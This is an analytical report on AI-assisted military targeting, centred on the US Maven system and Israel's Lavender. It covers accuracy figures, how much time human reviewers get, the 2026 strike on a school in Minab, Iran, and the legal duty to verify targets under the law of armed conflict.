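The most quoted accuracy figure for Maven, the American system, comes from US military tests. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a higher figure for an earlier, much less developed version of the software.

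| Figure | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 per cent, 2017 | People, vehicles and types of building identified in drone video, a week into trials in the Middle East | Trajectory Magazine |
| Under 50 per cent, early use in Somalia | Share of Maven's detections in drone video that were correct | Kraus |
| About 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for analysts, as of 2024 | Objects identified correctly, such as a truck and not a tree | Tech Brew |
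| About 90 per cent, 2023 | People marked by Lavender whose link to Hamas a sample check confirmed | +972 Magazine, cited by RUSI |

Lavender's 10 per cent error is the share of wrong names among the people it marked, while the Maven tests counted objects in images, so these figures do not show that Lavender is better than Maven. None of them gives the example's e, the share of candidates that are wrong for any reason when a reviewer receives them. They also don't measure how well analysts check Maven's answers, which is what matters for c.

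Accuracy also changes with conditions. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed its algorithms getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers quickly improved them. The quick improvement is a point in the system's favour, but an accuracy figure from last month may not hold today.

No test of Maven like the one from 2024 appears to have been published since. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, so 60 per cent is probably too low for the current version. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image recognition, claims "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), the agency's director said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. But the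 measure he offered as a "report card" was the models' speed, with their delay down 80 per cent in a year. He also announced that the agency had accredited two AI models under new reliability standards.

In March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the drones the United States was developing, although the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She added that the public has no concrete examples of where the military's algorithms are or are not reliable.

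### A correct label on the wrong target

Even perfect object recognition would leave some candidates wrong. Software may correctly label a building as a warehouse, but the label doesn't establish that the warehouse holds missiles, that they are still there, or that an attack would be lawful given who is nearby. In Belgrade in 1999, the bomber crew hit the intended building, but the target file was wrong about whose building it was. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, again raised the question of outdated target files.

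Suppose that seven of the ten wrong candidates in the example were misidentified objects, such as tractors labelled as launchers, and the other three were correctly identified buildings whose use had changed. Better recognition removes the seven and cuts the error share from 10 to 3 per cent. But a reviewer can spot a tractor at a glance, so the errors reviewers used to catch may have been the easy ones. If the six errors they stopped were all misidentified objects, they will now catch none, even with as much time as before. Reviewers can find the remaining errors only by checking other sources, such as a recent informant's report or a local telephone directory, and those take the longest to consult.

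Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, who had worked in targeting for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources behind an identification. He said images alone are difficult because the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image, whereas a face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at an airport passport camera. The agency was testing models that combine images with text, which could in time catch some outdated files as well as mislabelled objects.

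### The case for more accurate software

A lower error rate saves lives if the number of strikes stays the same. Suppose the command in the example can strike only 94 targets a day and picks them at random from those its reviewers approve. With the better software, about 2.4 of those strikes would be mistakes, compared with four before. The command would have to strike more than 156 targets a day to make more mistakes than it did with the old system.

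Even with many more strikes a day, total errors may fall if hitting a fixed number of real targets decides the war. Suppose the enemy has 9,000 such targets. The old system approves 90 of them a day, so it takes 100 days and makes 400 errors. The new one approves 970 a day and finishes in just over nine days, with about 237 errors. A defender of the technology can then argue that the error rate is the right measure, because it determines the number of errors in the whole campaign. This argument holds only if the target list is finite. A command loses the advantage if it adds less important targets as it runs out of important ones, as the Israeli army did with junior fighters.

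Software can also detect things that people miss. Kraus relates that during an American raid, an early Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A member of the Maven team argued that AI on drone cameras would have prevented the American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, though no one can test that claim now. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives rarely explain how. Kraus thinks the complaint is easy to answer, since software can spot civilians quickly, but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear because efficient targeting may lead to more strikes.

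Keeping target files current may be the most promising use of AI. In 1999, database upkeep was the dull work that American agencies dropped first, and tedium doesn't affect software. Whitworth reported that automation had cut the time to make a map from about two months to 20 minutes. His agency's maritime office was making 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors with an automated system that handles 1,100 messages a day. These examples involve maps and shipping warnings rather than target files, but software could similarly compare new images of a listed building with its old description and alert an analyst to a new playground.

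The broadest claim, that automation frees time for judgment, rests largely on Drew Cukor's recollection that gathering data used to leave little time for analysis. CSIS adds that Maven shows information about civilian populations on the same screen as enemy forces and available weapons, so an analyst no longer has to look for it elsewhere.

Lijo's model supports part of this claim. Errors get through at the rate q†, which is proportional to κ, the time it takes to find a mistake. A tool that halves κ therefore halves that rate, as long as the worker still has reason to check. Software that makes evidence easier to verify can improve the result in a way that more accurate nominations do not. The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the computer's output also matters. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed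 fewer rare cancers when they searched an X-ray before seeing the computer's marks, with no increase in false alarms.

In RUSI's analysis of Gaza, Noah Sylvia accepts that combining many AI-assisted reports could make analysts' decisions much more accurate, but concludes that Israel used its systems to expand and speed up targeting. He bases this conclusion mainly on press investigations that the Israeli army disputes.

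### How to tell where the saved time goes

To show that it uses the saved time for judgment, a command could publish, or at least give to an inspector, the minutes its reviewers spend on each candidate before and after a new tool arrives. It would also have to report how many candidates they reviewed and how many independent sources they opened. If the number of candidates rose and the minutes per candidate fell, the saved time went into reviewing more candidates.

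Longer reviews could still be careless, so the command would also need to measure c. Evans and colleagues planted known cases in their experiment, and suggest that hospitals could do so routinely to check the quality of their readings. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case as unusual. To restore lost effort, Yin and colleagues similarly propose deliberately giving people some wrong machine answers and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how often the machine fails.

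If the command planted 50 errors, the example's unhurried reviewers would catch about 30 and the hurried ones seven or eight, a difference too large to be chance. The command would have to be certain that no planted candidate could be sent to an aircraft as a target. It should also include some correctly identified buildings whose files are outdated, because a test that used only tractors would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

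Some errors would still get past both the machine and the reviewers. Lijo recommends having independent auditors examine finished work without knowing whether AI helped produce it, and reporting the errors they find together with the time saved. For strikes, that would mean investigating a random sample afterwards, including strikes nobody had complained about. Sylvia found no sign that the Israeli army was feeding the results of its strikes back into its systems.

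Reviewers' confidence would be a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a new display for checking the work of AI agents found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

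## The United States campaign in Iran and earlier use of Maven

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran in which its forces used the Maven Smart System to help find targets and plan strikes. Commanders wanted many strikes at once and software could help supply the targets, so staff faced pressure both to review more targets and to review them faster. The Pentagon has not published how long its staff spent on each target. The public evidence consists of strike totals, officials' assurances, and journalists' reporting on one strike, which hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people.

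### How fast the campaign moved

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to CSIS. A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA gives nearly 2,000 in the first 48 hours, but that figure includes Israeli strikes. Bloomberg counted more than 2,000 targets struck by American forces by 5 March, which implies about 200 a day after the first day. The Arms Control Association cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, which implies about 340 a day from 5 March until early April. These averages are rough because every total is a round minimum. Still, the first day's pace was about three times the later average, and planners had had the longest to prepare for that day.

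CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the comparison is loose. CSIS counts targets struck, while Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes the same 1,000 as targets selected and compares them with the number that staff could process without Maven. The older limit, under 100 a day, probably comes from the unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book. It was more likely a limit on how many newly found targets a staff could work through than a general limit on American air power, which it cannot have been because the ordinary air tasking cycle handles hundreds of targets a day without Maven.

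Many of the first day's targets had probably been developed before the war. Officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post. Nobody has published how many were ready when the war began. On the standard timetable, staff finish nominating targets 36 hours before a flying day begins, so most of the first day's approvals probably came before the war began. With targets prepared in advance, nobody had to review 1,000 files that day.

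The later weeks should be more informative about review, because staff use up the targets prepared before the war. If 3,000 of the 13,000 targets were ready when the war began, staff would have had to develop the other 10,000 in 38 days, or about 263 a day. With 20 reviewers on duty at any time, day and night, each new target could have received almost two hours of review. If 10,000 had been ready, the same reviewers could have spent six hours on each new target. But if Maven had sent them 5,000 candidates a day, the rate that Manson's official thought possible, they would have had less than six minutes for each. The strike total is consistent with all three cases. Just Security reasonably argues that the pace raises questions about how much scrutiny was realistic before each decision, but the pace alone is not enough to answer them.

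American officials have said more about the software than about the reviewers. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military confirming that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds. Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Neither statement covers the earlier review, in which an analyst decides what a building is. CSIS reports that human analysts are still responsible for validating the labels that Maven's software puts on objects, and that the system makes this quick. An analyst who checks a label might not check the file behind it.

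Many of the people using Maven were also new to it. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. If that is right and few people stopped using it, about three-quarters of users had less than a year's experience when the war began. Most of them probably do not review targets, and CSIS does not say how much training they receive. On 9 March, nine days after the strike on the school, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. He also called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of the department's strategy for linking its forces.

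### The school in Minab

The fullest public record of the attack on the Shajara Tayyiba primary school comes from Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls on the floor above. On the first morning of the war, the school announced that it was closing, and teachers began phoning parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

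The first missile hit at about 11.20. A surviving teacher said the second followed less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. Photographs show only a few walls still standing.

Early reports differed on the death toll. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) put it at about 165, while Iranian state media later counted 168 children and 14 teachers. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and a six-month-old fetus. Although most news reports describe a girls' school, 73 of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys and 47 were girls. Airwars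 has since identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and counts at least 95 wounded. The Airwars figure deserves the most weight because its researchers check official names against independent sources.

NPR's satellite images showed that the school was one of several buildings hit, apparently in a precision strike on the military complex. A stray shot is also unlikely because two missiles hit the same building. The weapons seem to have hit the targets that planners chose, as they did in Belgrade in 1999.

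The buildings had changed long before the strike. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and in 2022 new walls separated the medical clinic from the buildings around it. By 2026, any belief that the school was part of the base rested on information about ten years out of date.

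Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged at a briefing on 10 March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Experts told the Post that being next to a Guard compound, or even inside one, did not make the school or the clinic a legitimate target.

The Pentagon has not said who validated the target, or when. It is also unclear whether the school was added shortly before the war or came from an older list, drawn up when the building still belonged to the compound. If analysts added it in February 2026, they misidentified it during the rush to prepare. If it had been on the list for a decade, the first identification may have been correct, and the failure was that nobody checked it again.

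### What the inquiries have found

A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault within two weeks, a US official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The New York Times reported that American forces had hit the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors*. The military then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

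Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report published by KEYT. An official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By June the United States had gone no further in public than saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base, according to Airwars.

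In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting of the school strike. An American official told the agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Common Dreams (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of early December, the Pentagon was not known to have released the report, so the public knows the military's findings only through leaks.

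### Old data, haste, software or too few staff

Nearly every account of the strike mentions outdated intelligence, and the satellite images support this independently of any anonymous source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, describes flaws in two target databases run by the Defense Intelligence Agency and a delayed move to the newer one. It also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. An agency spokesperson did not directly address the flaws but pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

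The file was wrong because its data was old, but that doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake before the strike. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame*, people checking the target against an old file had little reason to question its military use unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. Military experts told the outlet that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. If nobody did, a reviewer who spent an hour on the file instead of a minute could still have approved the target. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check evidence outside the file.

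Three people told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. This account is the best evidence that haste played a part, though all three sources are anonymous. It also conflicts with the idea that reviewers had little reason for doubt. Both could be true if the warnings covered only the age of the intelligence and the note about a school was stored somewhere the reviewers did not look.

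A shortage of staff time does not easily explain ignoring the alerts. If one analyst could recheck a target in half an hour, twenty analysts on duty around the clock could have rechecked all 1,000 of the first day's targets in 25 hours and all 13,000 of the campaign's in two weeks. The United States chose when to attack and had been expanding its target lists for weeks, so Central Command could have found the time unless very few analysts were free or a recheck took far longer than half an hour.

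Staff may have skipped the rechecks for other reasons. If the platform attached the same warning to thousands of old files and most of those files proved harmless, staff could have learned to click past it. They may also have expected requests for more time to be poorly received. Seven weeks before the war, Hegseth wrote in his memorandum on military AI that moving too slowly was the greater risk. But no published account connects that memorandum to Minab, and CNN's sources did not describe a quota.

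There is less evidence for a software error than for the other explanations of the strike. Maven helped identify targets in the campaign, so it may have handled this one. But Just Security notes that officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a computer system's prompt for another check, which is the opposite of automation bias.

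Maven's test results do not help much to explain the mistake at Minab either, because that mistake was about who used the building, which such tests do not cover. They measure the share of objects Maven identifies correctly, which drops below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times.

Software could still have contributed in a way an accuracy test would miss. Semafor describes Maven as condensing hours or days of strike planning into minutes. Planners wasted some of that time moving data between systems, but the slower process also gave someone a chance to reopen an old file. A building shown on a live map beside fresh sensor data may also seem to have been checked more thoroughly than it was. No published evidence shows that either effect occurred in this case.

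Some targeting experts instead want more automation. The Los Angeles Times reported that a program could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag any anomaly for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged a school whose play area had been visible on Google Earth for nine years. But staff had reportedly ignored several warnings already, and they might have ignored this one too.

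The last explanation is that fewer people were working to limit civilian harm. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that the Pentagon cut the budget and staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent in the 18 months before the war. The centre develops doctrine and reviews procedures for reducing civilian casualties. Central Command's own casualty assessment team reportedly shrank from ten people to one. Developments Today is a minor outlet, and these figures need better documentation.

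These cuts would have done harm at different stages. Central Command's team reviewed strikes after they happened, so even ten people could not have prevented a mistake on the first morning, though they could have noticed patterns and prevented later mistakes. At about 340 strikes a day, one officer working 12 hours would have had two minutes for each strike, and ten officers would have had 21. Not every strike needs a full assessment, but someone has to decide which ones do. The centre does its work before strikes begin, and a larger staff there might have insisted that planners resolve every warning about old intelligence before a war. Nobody has shown that a larger staff would have reviewed this target.

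The explanations are compatible. A file can stay out of date because staff skip a recheck, and they may be more likely to skip it when nobody is responsible for requiring it. On the public evidence, it is close to certain that the file was outdated, probable that warnings were ignored, and plausible but unproven that the staff cuts had an effect. All three would be consistent with the assurance that a human made the final decision.

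If the school was the only mistaken target among the first 1,000, the error rate was lower than any published figure for Maven or its analysts. But the strike on the school killed more people than most air strikes on correctly chosen targets.

### The congressional hearing of 16 September

The Minab report was still secret when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's co-chairs, the Democrat James McGovern and the Republican Chris Smith, hosted the hearing. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed accountability, civilian protection and the loss of meaningful human control among its concerns.

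Three of the five witnesses came from research institutes or universities: Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. The other two were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch. According to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Joseph O Chapa*, Chapa is an Air Force officer who flew Predator drones, taught philosophy at the Air Force Academy and led an Air Force team on AI.

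Oliverio reported that the critics mainly warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets. One of their organisations, Human Rights Watch, calls in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until adequate rules and guarantees exist. It also wants states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force. The joint statement from Amnesty International USA, another of the critics' organisations, argues that Israel's use of AI in Gaza diluted human responsibility for life-and-death decisions and that the United States has followed its example. The statement also acknowledges that much about AI's precise role in the Iran strikes remains unclear.

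CSIS, by contrast, makes the case for using software to review drone footage in its explainer on Maven. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. If software reviews it first, people can concentrate on what matters and still check the software's labels. On this view, a ban would mean that people again miss evidence they don't have time to review, including evidence that civilians were present.

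The disagreement is partly about what counts as the "basis" of a decision. The Israeli army already says that its systems can never be the sole basis for a target, and American officials say that humans decide. Both could claim to comply with Human Rights Watch's moratorium without changing anything. A stricter reading would bar software from nominating targets, which would slow the supply of new candidates and leave more time to review each one. This might not have saved the school in Minab if people put the building on a target list years ago. It could have helped indirectly if a smaller list had left analysts more time to recheck old files.

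Information about how long human review takes would do more to settle the argument than another statement of principle. The Pentagon and Palantir are best placed to know what Maven's records contain, but neither had a representative on the witness list.

### Somalia after December 2017

Maven was eight years old by the time of the Iran war, so researchers have a longer record to examine. In November 2026, Airwars, in partnership with The Intercept, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of the American campaign in Somalia. American forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, mainly against the armed group Al Shabaab. Manson reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Engineers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

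The military keeps secret which strikes Maven aided, so Shabibi could not compare them with similar unaided strikes, which would be the ideal test. Shabibi instead compared civilian harm before and after the software's arrival. Harm increased after Maven arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. That lack of evidence is useful by itself, because supporters often present fewer civilian casualties as a reason to adopt such systems.

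The increase does not show that Maven caused the harm. Total deaths can rise because a force strikes more often, even if each strike becomes safer. President Trump had also approved looser limits on strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

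It is also unclear how much analysts used the software. In the early Somali trials, they soon gave up on its flickering boxes. Where that happened, Maven is unlikely to have caused or prevented much harm. A researcher could try to separate Maven's effect from that of wider policy changes by comparing Somalia with a similar war where Maven was not yet in use. Iraq and Syria are unsuitable for this comparison because Maven was introduced there in the same month as in Somalia.

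A strike in Syria shows more clearly how software can lead to an attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the village of Barisha. They focused most of their surveillance on the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home, reportedly after a day's work at an olive press. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

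Maven correctly detected a vehicle that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, which gave the commander another possible target to assess. Someone still had to establish who was inside in the middle of a raid, with most of the cameras pointed elsewhere. If the men had been fighters coming to Baghdadi's aid, the detection might have saved American lives, so the commander had very little time to find out. The military rejected Barakat's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

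## What the law requires when the attacker sets the pace

The commander at Barisha had the same legal duty to verify targets as the officers who planned the first day of the Iran campaign, though he had very little time to find out who was in the vehicle and they had weeks to check their files. Lawyers disagree about how far a shortage of time can excuse a limited check when the attacker created the shortage.

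### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, still applies to them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be part of customary law, both in wars between states and against armed groups. Michael Schmitt, who teaches law at West Point and the University of Reading, treats it as customary law in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*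 (2024). He adds that the United States and Israel accept the treaty's definition of a military objective.

In case of doubt, the treaty requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use. Outside the treaty, this presumption has weaker support than the duty to verify. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to deny that customary law included it, but a July 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicated a military objective. Britain, which has joined the treaty, applies the presumption to people only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Schmitt describes the general standard as reasonable grounds to believe that a target is lawful. Wolf asks what probability would be enough to treat someone as a fighter, but neither the treaty nor any of these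 standards sets one.

The presumption matters most when a reviewer runs out of time. A target reviewer who still has real doubts at that point must reject the target, whereas a patent examiner in the same position must approve the application. If hurried reviewers approve nearly every target, either they have no real doubts or they are not applying the presumption.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, a standard definition that Human Rights Watch traces to a treaty on mines and booby traps. States cannot cite military disadvantage to justify a deliberate attack on civilians. But Wolf concludes that they can cite it when they decline a check that would slow operations, tie up staff or let real targets escape. For example, Wolf notes that if reviewers spend longer on each candidate target,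 the same team clears fewer. In Wolf's reading, a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage.

Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake can turn a civilian into a target, including the choice of software, the features it looks for and the cut-off score. Otherwise careful work at one stage could be undone by carelessness at another, as when pilots fly so high for their own safety that they cannot tell a weapons factory from its civilian neighbours. A command whose analysts are short of time must therefore also consider raising the cut-off. How much that would help depends on the software's error rate, since halving the mistakes of a system that is wrong two times in ten protects far more people than halving those of a system that is wrong once in a hundred.

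### When the attacker creates the hurry

Human Rights Watch argues most directly against self-imposed haste. It accepts that operational constraints affect which precautions are feasible, but objects to a party that would "manufacture the very time pressure" it then uses as an excuse. If a force chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, the lack of time cannot excuse a missed precaution.

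In *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, the international lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey (2024) draw attention to the harm that unregulated decision support does to civilians. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight even when a human formally decides. Andersin (2025) concludes in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that commanders must ensure there is enough time to verify the targets an algorithm generates.

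The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, includes the duty to verify targets in its study of customary law. Wolf cites the ICRC's papers on AI among those that stress verification and examine the time, knowledge and biases of human operators. Human Rights Watch has a similar emphasis, but the ICRC's position does not amount to a rule that self-imposed haste never excuses weaker verification.

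Schmitt gives tempo more weight, arguing in an article for the Lieber Institute that the pace of a battle and the urgency of a target both help determine what is reasonable. Staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but verifying a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the moment takes far more effort. Schmitt thinks critics of the 20-second checks in Gaza look at one step of the process in isolation. But he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used its systems, and he calls reports of analysts accepting whatever the software produces especially troubling.

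The Israeli army reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on shift at a time and found it implausible that so few could review the targets diligently. If one lawyer had reviewed each target, they would have had an average of less than 17 minutes per review. Cox, a former American military lawyer who had taken part in thousands of such reviews, replied below the article that having a lawyer review every file is good practice but not always possible. Cox added that attacks in defence of troops require no formal collateral damage estimate, although the law still applies to them.

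Elliott answered that most of the 3,600 targets were probably not urgent. Israel had no troops in Gaza when the air campaign began, so the main threat from there was rocket fire. It is hard to believe that every target was an active launch site. This argument is persuasive for fixed buildings, although Hamas fighters were still inside Israel during the first days and the army had reason to fear that more would follow.

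Modirzadeh (2025) describes how lawyers in the American and allied armed forces are preparing for a war with a military equal such as China. They believe that prevailing legal expectations do not fit such a war, and want to restate the law in advance on terms that armed forces would find "credible and feasible" in a struggle for survival. Staff who learn a permissive reading of the law for that war may also apply it in a smaller one.

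Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether to take the attacker's plan as given. If a plan for 1,000 strikes in a day is one of the circumstances at the time, each reviewer need only do what the plan allows. But if the law covers the decision to adopt that plan, the planners had to ask whether a slower one was feasible. The two positions are still closer than they first appear, because Schmitt does not claim that a tempo the attacker chose counts as much as one the enemy imposed, and Human Rights Watch does not claim that tempo never counts.

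The treaty's wording also supports judging the plan. Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, and it separately requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, quoted by Wolf, also held that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on targets, work that starts long before a strike.

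The law's detailed duties apply to each attack, but no rule limits how many attacks a force may carry out in a day or sets a minimum time for a review. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) notes that commanders must decide in good faith on the information available, even under time pressure. This standard protects them from being judged in hindsight, but how much information they have depends partly on how long they chose to look.

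### A fixed building and a moving launcher

The same extra check can be feasible for one target but not for another. In a hypothetical case, one target is a warehouse in a planned strike, and nothing suggests that its contents are about to move. The other is a launcher that has just fired and may fire again while staff make the check.

| | Warehouse | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the identification is wrong | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
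| Civilians at risk if it is wrong | 50 | 4 |
| Share of mistakes the extra check would catch | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Civilian deaths the check prevents, on average | 1 | 0.08 |
| Deaths from enemy fire during the check, on average | 0 | 0.5 |

Human Rights Watch and Schmitt could agree on both cases. The law would require the extra check on the warehouse, because it saves one life on average and the delay does almost no military harm. For the launcher, a quick look at the live video may be all that is feasible, since the longer check would allow more deaths than it prevented.

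Schmitt and Human Rights Watch could still disagree about extra checks on 1,000 warehouses. At half an hour each, the checks would take 500 staff-hours, or 25 hours for a team of 20. A commander might argue that waiting another day would lose the advantage of surprise and let the enemy empty the warehouses. Those are real military disadvantages, and Schmitt's approach gives them weight. Human Rights Watch could reply that the attacker chose the date and should have finished the checks before setting it. That reply is strong if the attacker had weeks to prepare, as the United States did before the strikes that hit the school in Minab, but weaker if an enemy attack forced the campaign to begin that day.

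Either target can change category. A warehouse becomes urgent if lorries arrive to take the missiles away, and a launcher becomes less urgent once it has parked under an apartment block and its crew has left. A force can also create its own emergency by giving its reviewers so many warehouses to assess that nobody is free when a launcher appears. The attacker is then responsible for the lack of reviewers, even though the enemy determines how urgent the launcher is.

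When technology makes a check quicker, skipping it becomes harder to justify. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that when a technology makes additional precautions feasible, it can raise the legal standard. Schmitt similarly concludes that a force that has systems like Gospel and fails to use them might in some circumstances violate its duty to take precautions.

The Pentagon says new tools, including a Maven layer showing the civilian environment, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. At that rate, a half-hour check would take 54 seconds, and few commanders could call it impracticable. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that a faster check is not necessarily better. The Pentagon centre that developed the layer also shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according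 to the department's report to Congress.

### What current rules leave out

All these duties apply to strikes that software helped to plan, but few rules deal with the software itself. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and partly autonomous functions in other weapons. A program that suggests a building as a target to an analyst at headquarters is not a weapon, so the directive's requirements for testing and senior approval do not apply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It does not mention decision-support software, and lawyers debate whether it covers such software.

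In November 2026, states agreed to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. The rules are unlikely to cover systems like Maven, because a person still approves each strike. They could cover such systems indirectly if the drafters defined human control as having enough time and information to refuse a strike. A system whose operators approve targets too quickly to judge them might then count as autonomous. But the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules even for weapons that strike without a person's approval, so a broader definition would face strong opposition.

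Much of the diplomatic pressure also concerns autonomous weapons rather than decision support. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* covers a joint appeal by the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC, who warned of machines targeting people autonomously. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026) reports on separate three-day UN talks where governments and experts discussed military AI, including decision-support tools such as Maven and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. The talks were informal, held to consider what the General Assembly might do next, and the United States did not attend.

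Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' self-imposed "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the targeting tools the companies are already helping to build. The companies' safety tests do not cover military decision support, and laws modelled on those tests tend to leave it out too. Shoker formerly led the geopolitics team at OpenAI, one of these companies.

### The call for a ban

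In June 2026, Shoker and many others signed a joint statement, published by Amnesty International USA, that called for a halt to AI in targeting. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* dates the statement's publication to 15 June, with an update on 23 June. Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* describes the supporters as "more than 200 civil society organizations and individuals". The published list contains 137 organisations and 165 individuals, many of them employees of Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

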